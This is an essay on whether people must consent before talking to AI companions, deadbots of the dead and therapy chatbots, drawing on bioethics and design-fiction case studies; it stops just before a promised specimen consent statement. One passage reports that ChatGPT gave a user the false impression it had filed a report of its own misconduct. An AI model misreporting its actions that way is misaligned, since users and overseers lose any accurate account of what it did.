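# Consent from the people who talk to AI companions, therapy chatbots and simulated persons

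## Who is asked for permission, and what consent is

Several companies build chatbots that imitate a particular person, living or dead, from that person's messages, recordings and photographs. Suppose a man in his sixties agrees to have one made of himself. He picks the material, corrects the chatbot's answers, pays for the service years ahead and names his daughter as its user. A few days after his funeral, she gets an email inviting her to start. The company has his written permission, but nobody asked her beforehand. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, the researcher Nowaczyk-Basińska discusses a similar imagined case, which she and a colleague wrote to explore the consent of the person who uses the bot.

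Arguments about consent and AI are usually about whether people in the father's position agreed to the use of their writing, voice or face in a system. The daughter's position raises a separate question, which is whether people should have to agree before they talk to an AI companion, a therapy chatbot or a simulated person, knowing what the system is. This question comes up well beyond simulations of the dead.

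The father is a data donor, a person whose data someone used to build the system, willingly or not. The daughter is an interactant, a person who converses with a deployed AI system, whether or not she chose it, built it or paid for it. One person can be both. The father was both while he tested his own chatbot, and the user of an ordinary companion app becomes a donor as she talks if the company trains on her messages. But agreeing to one role does not mean agreeing to the other, and still less does it mean another person has agreed. Some researchers therefore propose a principle of mutual consent for simulations, under which donor and interactant must both agree. Data collection already has a version of this problem. For New Design Congress' *The Limits to Digital Consent*, researchers interviewed five people who work with underrepresented communities, and one pointed out that anyone who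 opts in to a platform is also consenting on behalf of others.

### Companion chatbots and their users

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system, such as Replika or Character.AI, that people design or use to sustain a social or emotional relationship over many conversations. Legislators define the category differently. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes a US House bill that would cover only software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. California's statute instead defines companion chatbots by capability. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exemptions for uses such as customer service.

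The difference matters because many people find company in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which weren't built for that. A test of primary purpose excludes those conversations, while a test of capability may include them.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In the same survey, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4%, or roughly ten million people, for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Using them for emotional support is more common among young adults, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates. Worldwide, people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times by July 2025,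 according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service, but downloads don't show how many people kept using the apps.

### The parts of informed consent

Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has heard the relevant facts, understands them and chooses freely. The idea comes from medicine and research on human subjects. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp list these five elements in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, and write that there may be more consensus on this list than on anything else in the literature. A US national commission had already named information, comprehension and voluntariness in the Belmont Report (1979), a statement of principles for research. The commission dealt with competence separately, as a duty to protect people whose capacity to decide for themselves is limited.

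The table applies the five parts to chatbots, with an invented case in which each one fails.

| Part | What it requires | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person is able to weigh the choice | A man in a psychotic episode signs up for a companion that he takes for a spirit |
| Disclosure | The operator tells the person the facts that bear on the choice | The operator knows that heavy users struggle to stop, and does not mention it |
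| Understanding | The person grasps those facts | A user reads that the chatbot is software and goes on believing that a counsellor checks its replies |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or improperly pressures the person | A son tells his mother he will visit less unless she talks to the companion he bought her |
| Authorisation | The person intentionally gives permission | A widow answers a simulation of her husband because its messages keep coming, and never gave anyone leave to send them |

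Faden and Beauchamp reject the five elements as a definition, because a physician who undergoes a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure. So could an engineer who signs up for the companion she built. On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, acts intentionally, and authorises a professional to do something. They take authorising to mean handing over one's own authority to act and taking on some of the responsibility for what follows. They restrict the definition to medicine and research, so anyone who applies it to chatbots is arguing by analogy and has to show that a conversation with a machine resembles treatment or research in the relevant respects.

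How much the operator would have to disclose is also unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out three legal standards: what professionals in the field customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and what this particular person, given her own values, would find pertinent. The Belmont commission rejected the professional standard for research, on the ground that research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. That seems true of companion chatbots as well, since they have no settled profession whose customs could fix what a user ought to hear. The reasonable-person standard looks more workable. It still leaves open whether a reasonable person choosing a companion would want to know, say, how the company makes money from long conversations. (Probably yes.)

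### Notice, assent and terms of service

Three other things are fairly often mistaken for consent. One is notice, which means telling people a fact without asking their permission. California's law, for example, requires an operator to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. By default, the operator must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours to users it knows to be minors. Neither provision requires the operator to wait for the user to agree. Notice can provide the disclosure that consent requires, and perhaps some understanding, but not authorisation.

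Assent is going along with something. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a patient who submits to a doctor's orders much as a schoolchild submits to the principal's punishment. They don't resist, but they haven't given permission either. A care-home resident who replies politely to a talking tablet a nurse has put in front of her may be assenting in the same way.

Accepting terms of service often counts as agreement in law. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish consent as autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which satisfies whatever rules an institution has adopted, and a person can give one without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old agrees, after long thought and detailed discussion with the surgeons, to give her twin sister a kidney. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective because the age of consent to surgery in her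 state is twenty-one. The reverse happens when a user taps "accept" on terms that, like most people, she has not read. The company may be able to enforce the agreement, but she has hardly authorised anything in particular. Health professionals call the medical equivalent, getting a patient's signature on the form, "consenting the patient".

### What the user is agreeing to

Consent has to be consent to something, and a chatbot user may face three separate decisions. The first is whether to allow the use of her data. The second is whether to agree to a treatment or a study, such as a trial of a therapy chatbot. The third is whether to agree to the interaction itself, in which this system, in this role, talks to her.

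Much of the existing system for obtaining consent concerns data, which is a narrow kind of permission. For example, a 2026 California bill would require companion chatbots to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent affirmatively consents to a lasting memory, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The parent decides only what the chatbot may retain, so a child whose parent refuses can still talk to it every day.

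Medicine and research have the most developed procedures for the second decision, but these bring their own problem, the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake something that is not treatment, or is weaker than treatment, for care designed around their needs. Nobody offered the daughter the third decision. A person can also answer it differently from the other two. Someone might be glad to have a companion but object to the company storing what she tells it, or might let researchers read her old messages but not want a chatbot to write back to her.

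### The claims that consent would waive

Philosophers mostly explain consent by what it removes. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, says that permissive consent releases people from duties. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, call consent valid when it successfully waives a right. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, stress that the waiver is controlled and specific, so a patient who agrees to one operation waives her claim against that operation only.

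On this account, if talking to a person violates none of her claims, she has nothing to waive, and asking her permission is a courtesy. A novelist, for example, doesn't need readers' permission to write something that may make them cry. In medicine, much of the need for consent comes from the patient's claim against unwanted touching, but a chatbot touches nobody. Anyone who argues that chatbot users must consent therefore has to find other claims, and there are four plausible ones.

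The claim against being deceived is the firmest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that lies about pertinent matters violate the requirement of informed consent, as do statements so obscure that the speaker can foresee confusion. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it is human violates this claim. People can presumably waive the claim, as players in a role-playing game do. Someone who asks Character.AI for a pirate has asked for pretence, but she waives the claim only for the pretence she knows about.

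Users also have a claim against being exposed to undisclosed risks. The Congressional Research Service lists psychological distress, addictive behaviour and emotional dependence among the harms that researchers have linked to companion chatbots, but also cites studies in which the chatbots temporarily reduced loneliness. Most of this knowledge comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves. An operator cannot disclose risks that nobody has discovered, and bioethicists generally accept that such ignorance does not invalidate consent. Users can still claim that the operator should disclose the risks it knows of, and arguably also that it should admit how little anyone knows about long-term effects.

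A claim against experimentation without permission has the strongest institutional backing, at least where research rules apply. The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, whereas practice aims only at the well-being of the individual. A company that gives half its users a more affectionate companion to see whether they stay longer is testing a hypothesis. It might reply that it wants a better product and not general knowledge. In that case the report's definition may not cover the test, though the users are in much the same position either way.

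The daughter has a claim against uninvited contact. It is weak against a single email, since strangers write to one another all the time. It is stronger when the messages keep arriving, and stronger still when they come in the voice of a parent who has just died. Consent is usually required for substantial intrusions into a person's private sphere as well as her body, and a series of such messages to someone in mourning looks substantial.

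### The objection that users have already agreed

An obvious view is that anyone who opens an app and types has already agreed. On this view, nobody forced them, they can close the app whenever they like, and a consent form would only ask them to repeat what their actions have just shown.

This is partly right, because consent does not have to be spoken. A patient who doesn't object when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly consented, and the convention is clear enough that both of them know it. Likewise, someone who downloads Replika and types a greeting has invited a reply. She has waived any claim against uninvited contact, at least until she asks for the messages to stop.

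The other three claims are the problem, because a person can choose to act without knowing what she has chosen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a person consents to something under a description. The user who types a greeting has agreed to exchange messages with a chatbot. If the exchange is also a test of which persona keeps people talking longest, she has not agreed to it under that description unless she knew. No convention makes typing a greeting count as accepting such a test, in the way that convention makes the patient's silence count as accepting the needle. Millum and Bromwich hold that valid consent requires some understanding as well as competence and voluntariness. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* sets out a later, seven-part list of elements by Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress, which marks the same gap by counting the decision in favour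 of a plan separately from the authorisation of it. Opening the app is a decision, but whether it authorises anything beyond a reply depends on what the user thought she was permitting.

Implied consent is easier to defend on the view, held by some philosophers, that consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, even if she neglected to use it. On that view, an operator that puts the main facts plainly in front of its users has done its part, and users who skip them cannot complain later. This seems reasonable only where users could have learned the facts, which excludes an unannounced experiment or a risk that the operator kept to itself. Timing matters too. New Design Congress observes that permission prompts tend to interrupt something a person is already trying to do, so that declining means abandoning it. A companion app that raises its risks midway through a first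 confiding conversation would be giving the user a rather poor opportunity to understand them.

After a month with a companion, regular users may know what talking to it is like far better than they could have learned from any consent form, so their decision to keep talking counts for more as consent than their first greeting did. This argument is weaker for facts users can't observe, and for effects that develop slowly and change how they judge the relationship.

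None of these arguments helps the company that emailed the daughter. She had not opened an app when the first email came, so she had done nothing that implied agreement. If she follows the link, it may be out of curiosity or duty, or because a message from her father is hard to ignore in the week after his funeral. The company could have learned which only by asking her first.

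## Simulations of real people and consent from both sides

The case that Nowaczyk-Basińska discussed with Science News is one of three stories that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) wrote to study deadbots in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*. A digital duplicate is an AI system that imitates a particular real person, and a deadbot is a digital duplicate of someone who has died. Besides donors and interactants, the paper distinguishes data recipients, who hold messages or recordings from which somebody could build a duplicate of the donor. A widow with twenty years of texts from her husband is a data recipient even if she never uses them. If she uploads them and talks to the result, she becomes an interactant too.

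Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska used design fiction. They invented three products, with slogans, business models and mock-up screens, and wrote a story about the customers of each. This is a good way to reveal a problem that existing technology and law would allow, but it can't measure how common the problem is. They also chose what their characters would feel, so a character's distress is not evidence that real people in her position would feel the same.

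### Henry, Rebecca and Simon

Henry is sixty-seven and in palliative care. Over a few weeks he secretly builds a deadbot of himself with a service called Stay, so that his grandchildren can get to know him. He thinks it might also be a meaningful way to say goodbye to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. He names them as people who will interact with it, but doesn't ask them first. A few days after the funeral, they both get an email with a link to the deadbot.

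Rebecca follows the link and at first finds the conversations surprisingly comforting. Simon prefers to grieve in his own way and doesn't follow the link. Stay then sends him a barrage of notifications, reminders and updates, including emails composed by the deadbot. The daily conversations begin to exhaust Rebecca. She thinks about stopping, but she feels guilty because her father wanted her and her children to use the deadbot, and she worries about what would happen to it. After seeing a therapist and talking at length with Simon, she asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years and deactivating the deadbot would break its contract with him.

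Henry gave valid consent, but his children's consent is missing at several points. When he entered their names, he could have asked them, and Stay could have required him to confirm that he had. After the funeral, Stay could still have asked whether they wanted to hear from it at all, but its email invited them to start. Simon's silence was about as clear a refusal as most people ever give to an email, and Stay treated it as a reason to write again.

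Rebecca agreed in the sense that she followed the link and kept talking, but she had no effective way to withdraw her agreement. She could have stopped logging in, though Simon's experience suggests what would have followed. In the product description that accompanies the story, interactants pay a monthly subscription, which would at least have let her end the service by not paying. Henry removed that option by prepaying, presumably as a kindness.

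In another of the stories, the donor has not consented. Bianca uploads messages from her late grandmother, Laura, to an app called MaNana, which gives her a free deadbot in exchange for advertising. One evening, while she is cooking Laura's carbonara, the deadbot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca more or less agreed to this when she signed up, but Laura could not have, because she died before apps like MaNana were widely known. Bianca can delete her account but not the deadbot.

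### The principle of mutual consent

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska respond to Simon's case with the principle of mutual consent. It requires the donor's agreement and the interactant's "explicit consent before being introduced to any specific re-creation service", their term for a service that makes deadbots. The company may ask the interactant before or after the donor's death, as long as it does so before the first contact.

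They draw several design rules from this. People should be able to talk to a deadbot only on a dedicated platform they choose to visit, and the service should send no notifications or reminders outside it. Deadbots should stay off social media and other public sites, unless they imitate historical public figures. Interactants should be able to stop at any point, through an opt-out procedure that gives them some sense of closure. The service should also have a procedure for retiring the deadbot, on request or after a period of disuse. Hollanek suggests in a University of Cambridge statement that this could be a digital funeral.

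In practice the principle is stricter about interactants than about donors. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want services to seek explicit consent from donors, but they reject a ban on deadbots of relatives who never gave it, partly because companies would find such consent hard to verify. Instead, they would have the service ask whoever uploads the data questions such as whether the donor ever talked about how they would like to be remembered. So Bianca could probably go ahead after some reflection, while Stay could not introduce Simon to his father's deadbot without Simon's consent. This difference seems defensible because the company can still ask Simon, and he is the one who would receive the messages.

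The rule about dedicated platforms conflicts with at least one large company's idea of the product. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving* describes a US patent that Meta obtained in December 2025 for a model that would keep up a person's social media activity during a long break or after death, for example by liking and commenting on posts. A patent doesn't show that Meta will build this. If Meta did, the dead person's friends would come across the duplicate in their feeds, whether or not they had agreed to.

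Smaller shared spaces have the same problem. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026), in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, imagine a woman named Anne Clark whose family can add her deadbot to their group chats. If three of her children wanted it there and a fourth did not, the fourth would have to put up with it or leave the chat.

Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, include mutual consent among the features of an acceptable simulation, but a case they recount from China shows that other people might need protection too. Fans made an AI avatar of the late singer Qiao Renliang without permission, and his parents were outraged. They said that the video "exposed scars" and that nobody had obtained their consent. The parents were not the donors and may not have been the intended audience, so a rule that requires consent only from those two parties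 could miss them. The rule against public appearances would have helped them more.

Similar proposals now cover people who are still alive. *Non-death loss and GenAI* proposes a framework for a "PremorbidBot", a simulation of a living person as they were before an illness changed them. The framework requires "dual informed consent", from the person (or a surrogate) and from the caregiver who will talk to the simulation, with periodic reassessment. A living person can at least take part in that reassessment for as long as the illness allows.

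### Whether transparency would be enough

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask for less on the interactant's behalf. In 2024 they proposed a principle for digital duplicates in general, which they hoped people with very different moral views could accept. On their principle, it is permissible to create and use a duplicate under these five conditions:

1. **Informed consent.** The person copied knows who is copying them and for what purpose, can try the duplicate before its release, and can withdraw consent later.
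2. **Positive value.** The duplicate does at least a little good, by a standard that others could endorse. Amusing its owner is enough, but enriching a fraudster isn't.
3. **Transparency.** The people who interact with the duplicate know that it is one.
4. **Mitigation.** Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. **Non-authenticity.** The occasion doesn't call for the real person. Someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings may not send a duplicate instead.

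Danaher and Nyholm argue that a duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible, though not necessarily a good idea, and that one that fails a condition might still be permissible. Their discussion of consent concerns the person copied. For the people who talk to the duplicate, they emphasise transparency, because someone who doesn't know she is talking to a duplicate is easier to manipulate and more likely to become too attached. They give the example of a duplicate of your doctor telling you that you have cancer. You would probably take the news more seriously if you thought the real doctor was speaking.

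Simon's case is difficult for the principle, because a single duplicate that met all five conditions and was still wrong would show that they are not sufficient. Henry consented, since he built the deadbot himself. It had some value, at least for Rebecca in the early days. It was also transparent, because the first email told Simon that he could start interacting with his father's deadbot. Even if Stay had put a warning at the top of every message, Simon would have been no better off, because he never mistook the deadbot for his father. His problem was that it kept writing to him, and each warning would have come in another message.

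Danaher and Nyholm could reply that Stay fails their other conditions. Perhaps a father's farewell to his children has to come from the father himself. More plausibly, a company that sends a barrage of reminders when someone doesn't respond is not taking appropriate steps to reduce risk. This second reply is good, but it concedes most of what Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want. The obvious way to reduce the risk of distressing Simon is to find out beforehand whether he wants any contact, which amounts to asking for his consent.

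In many other settings, transparency is probably enough. A student who opens her professor's duplicate for help with an essay, or a museum visitor who questions a duplicate of John Stuart Mill, knows what it is, starts the conversation and can end it. A consent form would do very little for either of them. The case for asking first is stronger when the duplicate starts the conversation, and when the person it talks to loved or feared the original. A correct label would hardly help a survivor of domestic abuse who runs into an AI version of her abuser, an example Spitale and Germani mention.

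OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska report it, required a chatbot that simulated a real person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", with an exception for historical public figures. The provision they quote doesn't mention permission from the person who talks to the chatbot.

Joshua Barbeau used the website Project December to talk to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. According to Spitale and Germani, OpenAI had earlier cut off the site's access to its GPT-3 model temporarily, citing concerns about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent. That concern applied to Barbeau's fiancée, who had not agreed to the conversation, though Barbeau had. In the case of Henry and Simon, the simulated person agreed and the person talking to the simulation did not.

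*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can vary between fields such as medicine and entertainment. The paper has 23 authors, including Nyholm, and grew out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025).

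Only one of those four values involves permission, and that permission concerns information, which sounds more like the donor's consent than the interactant's. Simon's protection would then have to come from the assessment of harm, or from reading "appropriate access" to include the deadbot's access to him as well as his access to it.

Two or three unwanted emails would do Simon little damage, and someone weighing that against Henry's last wish and Rebecca's comfort might well allow them. Under mutual consent, the emails would be wrong even if Simon shrugged them off. Readers who think uninvited contact wrongs a person only when it hurts them will prefer to weigh harms. But they also have a reason to ask first, because the company can't tell in advance how each sibling will react. Rebecca and Simon lost the same father, yet she found comfort in the deadbot and he felt uneasy about it.

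### What people who use deadbots report

There is little evidence about real users. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people who had used deadbots, and found that the deadbots gave them a private space to grieve without social pressure and a way to address unresolved emotions. The users also created much of the person they talked to by selecting what went in, adjusting the deadbot over time and filling the gaps from imagination. The result was an idealised figure that mixed real memories with what they wanted the person to be.

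At first, using the deadbot reinforced and idealised the users' memories. Later, AI-generated memories began to blur with real ones. Li and Lan raise concerns about memory distortion and dependency, and call for clinical research on the long-term effects.

Li and Lan's 26 interviews can show that such things happen but not how often. The interviewees had also helped shape the deadbots they used, so their experience is closer to Bianca's than to Simon's. A study of users would be unlikely to include someone who ignored the first email and resented the rest.

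Before using a deadbot of her father, a reasonable person would want to know that she might later find it hard to tell what he said from what the deadbot said. This blurring of memories also makes her continued use weaker evidence of consent, because it happens slowly and she may have trouble noticing it in herself.

Some other evidence is more encouraging but less direct. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up some bond with the dead, such as through dreams or by talking at a graveside, so wanting to talk to a dead parent is not in itself a sign of a problem. They also report that some early users found the conversations cathartic. Critics worry that users could become dependent or get stuck in their grief, and Lindemann has proposed regulating deadbots as medical devices. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*,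 participants thought that deadbots would bring comfort, particularly after a sudden death. But the study measured public opinion, which is a poor substitute for following bereaved people who use deadbots and those who turn them down.

There is demand for simulations of the dead. Chinese companies have offered simple avatars for as little as ¥20 (about $3), and Spitale and Germani cite an engineer at the social media company Weibo who said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead for the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival. Spitale and Germani suggest that a simulation may feel like a natural extension of remembrance where people already commune with their ancestors. But the engineer counted whole families, and some of them presumably included someone in Simon's position.

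### A dying person's wish and a survivor's refusal

Suppose Henry had asked Simon whether he wanted the deadbot, and Simon had said no, but Henry still wanted him to have it. Under mutual consent, Simon can veto this, and Henry might fairly want to know why.

Henry could compare the deadbot to a letter. A dying father who leaves a sealed letter for his son does not normally ask permission first, and most people would think it odd if he did. The son may find the letter painful, but few would say his father wronged him by writing it. People care about what happens after their deaths, and the law on wills gives them some say in it. Henry has also spent several of his last weeks making the deadbot, partly for his grandchildren, who would lose the chance to use it if their parents had it switched off.

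The comparison with a letter suits some products. Kozlovski and colleagues explain that HereAfter AI and StoryFile retrieve answers that the person recorded, whereas services such as Project December and You, Only Virtual generate new ones in the person's style. A letter arrives once, in words that Henry chose, and Simon can leave it in a drawer for ten years. A collection of Henry's recordings would be fairly close to that, provided that nobody pestered Simon to listen to it. Stay's deadbot is less like a letter because it writes things that Henry never said, and Stay sends more of them when Simon doesn't answer.

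Simon's best argument is that Henry's wish was partly about Simon. Henry could waive claims over his own words and voice, but not his son's claim against unwanted contact. An heir may refuse a house, however much the dead person wanted her to have it, and it would be strange if a conversation were harder to refuse. Being able to refuse is more pressing in grief because, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska stress, people grieve in very different ways, and a deadbot that arrives days after the funeral imposes one of those ways on everybody.

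Henry also can't change his mind any more. Danaher and Nyholm say that a donor's consent should be ongoing, so donors should be able to withdraw it and should be asked again when the use changes. They accept that people can consent before death to a duplicate that others will use afterwards, but a dead donor can't withdraw consent or be asked again. The company is holding Rebecca to what Henry wanted before he died, though he might have cancelled the subscription himself if he had seen how tired the conversations made her.

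Simon's argument about contact seems clearly better. If he refuses, Henry loses one of the people he hoped to reach, but the deadbot can still exist for the others. If Henry gets his way, Simon gets messages he has said he doesn't want, in his dead father's voice. Henry's prepayment may oblige the company to keep the deadbot running, but it is hard to see why it should oblige Simon to hear from it.

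Deletion is a harder question. Rebecca wanted the deadbot gone, not just its messages stopped, but deleting it would also take it away from the grandchildren, whom nobody has asked. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's retirement procedure doesn't clearly settle this, because they describe requests as coming from a data recipient who created the deadbot, and here the donor created it. The deadbot would eventually be retired if nobody used it. They don't specify how long that should take, though they mention that Google deletes accounts after at least two years of inactivity. They would also limit deadbots to adults, so if the grandchildren are young, Henry's deadbot might be retired before any of them is old enough to use it.

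A compromise would be to keep the deadbot dormant. It would send no messages and open only for relatives who asked for access, and the family would decide its future on an agreed date. Henry would get less than he paid for, and Rebecca would still know it was there.

Much of the trouble comes from Henry's secrecy, which Nowaczyk-Basińska emphasised when she described the case to Science News. But asking beforehand isn't easy either, because few people want to refuse a dying parent. Rebecca felt guilty about stopping even though she had made no promise. If she had agreed at her father's bedside, the company should probably have asked her again after his death before acting on it.

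A request made afterwards is itself an uninvited message. The least intrusive version might be a single plain note from the executor, not in Henry's voice, with silence counting as a no. Relatives could still apply pressure, and Spitale and Germani imagine one of them demanding, "Why are you not talking to Dad's bot?"

Some people would also lose something under this rule. Rebecca had not expected to find the deadbot comforting, and if asked in the week of the funeral, she might have said no and missed the good part of the experience along with the bad. If the deadbot were left dormant, she could change her mind a year later, when the choice would probably be easier.

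## Therapy chatbots and the medical model of consent

While Rebecca was deciding whether to give up her father's deadbot, she saw a therapist. A therapist normally needs a client's informed consent before starting treatment, but the company that ran the deadbot needed only Rebecca's email address. Many people now take problems to a chatbot that they might have taken to a therapist, so the rules for therapists are an obvious place to look for a standard of consent.

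### How a therapist obtains consent

Suppose a man sees a therapist about panic attacks. She suggests a treatment, perhaps twelve weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour, and explains what it is for. She tells him how likely it is to help and what the risks are, including that he may feel worse for a while when he starts facing situations he has been avoiding. She also describes the alternatives, such as medication, another kind of therapy or no treatment. Then she checks that he has understood, for instance by asking him to describe the plan in his own words, and asks whether he wants to go ahead. If the plan changes or the attacks don't improve, she asks him again, and he can stop at any time.

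Therapists also explain their own role, a practice known as role induction. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the therapist explains the ways the relationship differs from a friendship or a romance, why she works as she does, and what the client can do if he feels unsupported. She explains the limits of confidentiality, including her duty to report certain threats, before he discloses anything sensitive, so that he knows those limits when he decides what to tell her.

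American courts mostly judge disclosure by either a professional standard, which asks what a reasonable clinician would say, or a reasonable-patient standard, which asks what a reasonable patient would want to know. The Kansas Supreme Court applied the professional standard in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). The leading case for the reasonable-patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), brought by a man who became paralysed at nineteen after a back operation. His surgeon estimated the risk of paralysis at about 1% but had not mentioned it. The court held that doctors' customs could not determine what a patient was entitled to be told.

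A reasonable patient would surely want to know how often a therapy chatbot misses a suicidal message. Therapists have hardly any customs about explaining this, so professional custom is not much more help with therapy chatbots than with AI companions.

### Who takes these steps for a chatbot

The table compares the same steps for a human therapist, a chatbot sold as mental health support, and a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that someone uses as a therapist. It shows the usual arrangement for each, but products vary.

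| Step | Human therapist | Therapy chatbot | General chatbot used as a therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the nature and purpose of treatment | The therapist | The company, in its marketing and terms | Nobody, since the company didn't set out to offer treatment |
| Explain risks and benefits | The therapist | The company, which has a reason to dwell on the benefits | The company, at most in general warnings about errors |
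| Explain alternatives | The therapist | The company, often only by listing crisis lines | Nobody, unless the user asks the chatbot |
| Check understanding | The therapist | Nobody, unless a clinician is involved | Nobody |
| Ask for permission | The therapist | The company, through its terms of service | The company, but for an account and not for therapy |
| Revisit consent | The therapist | Usually nobody, though some chatbots repeat reminders | Nobody, though the user can stop |

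A clinician who recommends a therapy chatbot can take most of these steps herself. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) describes one such product, Happify Health's Anna, which required a clinician's recommendation. But when someone downloads an app on her own, nobody is responsible for noticing if she misunderstands it.

With a general chatbot, it is hard to say when anyone should ask the user for consent. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Song and colleagues with people who used chatbots for mental health support. None had started using chatbots for that purpose, and several had first wanted help with programming. If a conversation about spreadsheets turns into one about a divorce, the user may never decide to begin anything like therapy. Some products fall between general chatbots and therapy chatbots. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish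 out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening.

The chatbot could itself list alternatives or ask a user to explain the plan back, and it could repeat these steps as often as the user needs. But a chatbot can be wrong about its own service. Pendse and colleagues recount the case of a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. When he tried to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report. A company that leaves consent to its chatbot would have to check that the chatbot gives people accurate information about confidentiality and emergencies.

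### Therapeutic misconception

Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named the therapeutic misconception in a 1982 paper on consent to psychiatric research. They found that participants tended to assume that a study's procedures were meant for their own treatment. A participant assigned a drug at random might believe that the doctors had chosen it to suit her, even though the researchers had explained the randomisation. Her consent is then defective, because she agreed to personal care but is getting a protocol designed to answer a scientific question.

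Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon apply the idea to mental health chatbots. In their version, the user overestimates how much therapy a chatbot can provide and underestimates its limits. Their example is an invented patient, Jane, who has lost her job and lives two hours from her therapist. The therapist suggests a chatbot for $10 a month, which will track Jane's mood, offer some CBT and send the therapist weekly reports. Jane and the therapist will meet only as needed instead of every week.

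For a month Jane feels much better, and she tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Then a stressful new job brings her depression back, and she mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbot responds with exercises, reading material and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who phones Jane. Jane says that the chatbot's limited responses disappointed her and that it couldn't give her the care she needed.

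Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon say that Jane misread the chatbot's role, because the therapist had presented it as a support, never a replacement. This seems a little hard on Jane, who was right that the chatbot had replaced most of her sessions. Her mistake was to think it would be as good as those sessions when things went wrong, and nothing in the story suggests that the therapist told her it wouldn't be.

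They identify four sources of the misconception. One is marketing. The maker of Woebot, a CBT chatbot that was shut down in 2025, stated on its website that the chatbot should "not replace clinical care", but also that traditional care isn't always there when people need it. Another is the bond that users form with the chatbot, which researchers call a digital therapeutic alliance. Some users felt that Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", although it reminded them that it was not.

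Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon also list bias as a source, since a chatbot whose designers excluded some groups from its development may fail members of those groups who expected it to work for them. The remaining source concerns autonomy. A user may believe she is managing her own recovery while she becomes more isolated and stops asking why she couldn't get a therapist.

Marketing and a bond with the chatbot can lead users to false beliefs about it, but bias can make even a reasonable belief false for some users. For example, a Spanish speaker may expect a chatbot to understand her as well as it understands English speakers, without any advertisement having misled her. The company can find out whether that is true much more easily than she can.

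The 1982 idea was about a mistake over purpose, in which participants thought that researchers were choosing what was best for them. Jane's mistake is about the chatbot's competence, and such mistakes should become less common as chatbots improve. Better chatbots would not remove the mistake about purpose, because a very good one could serve the company's commercial interests as easily as a poor one. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon warn that users who trust a chatbot may overlook those interests, such as selling their data.

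Gretchen Rydin, a legislator who sponsored Colorado's law on AI in psychotherapy, has said that patients are mistaking chatbots for "legitimate therapy", according to DHInsights.

### A specimen consent statement

The obvious remedy is to tell people plainly what they are getting. The following statement is for Alder, an invented product that offers CBT exercises to American adults with depression.

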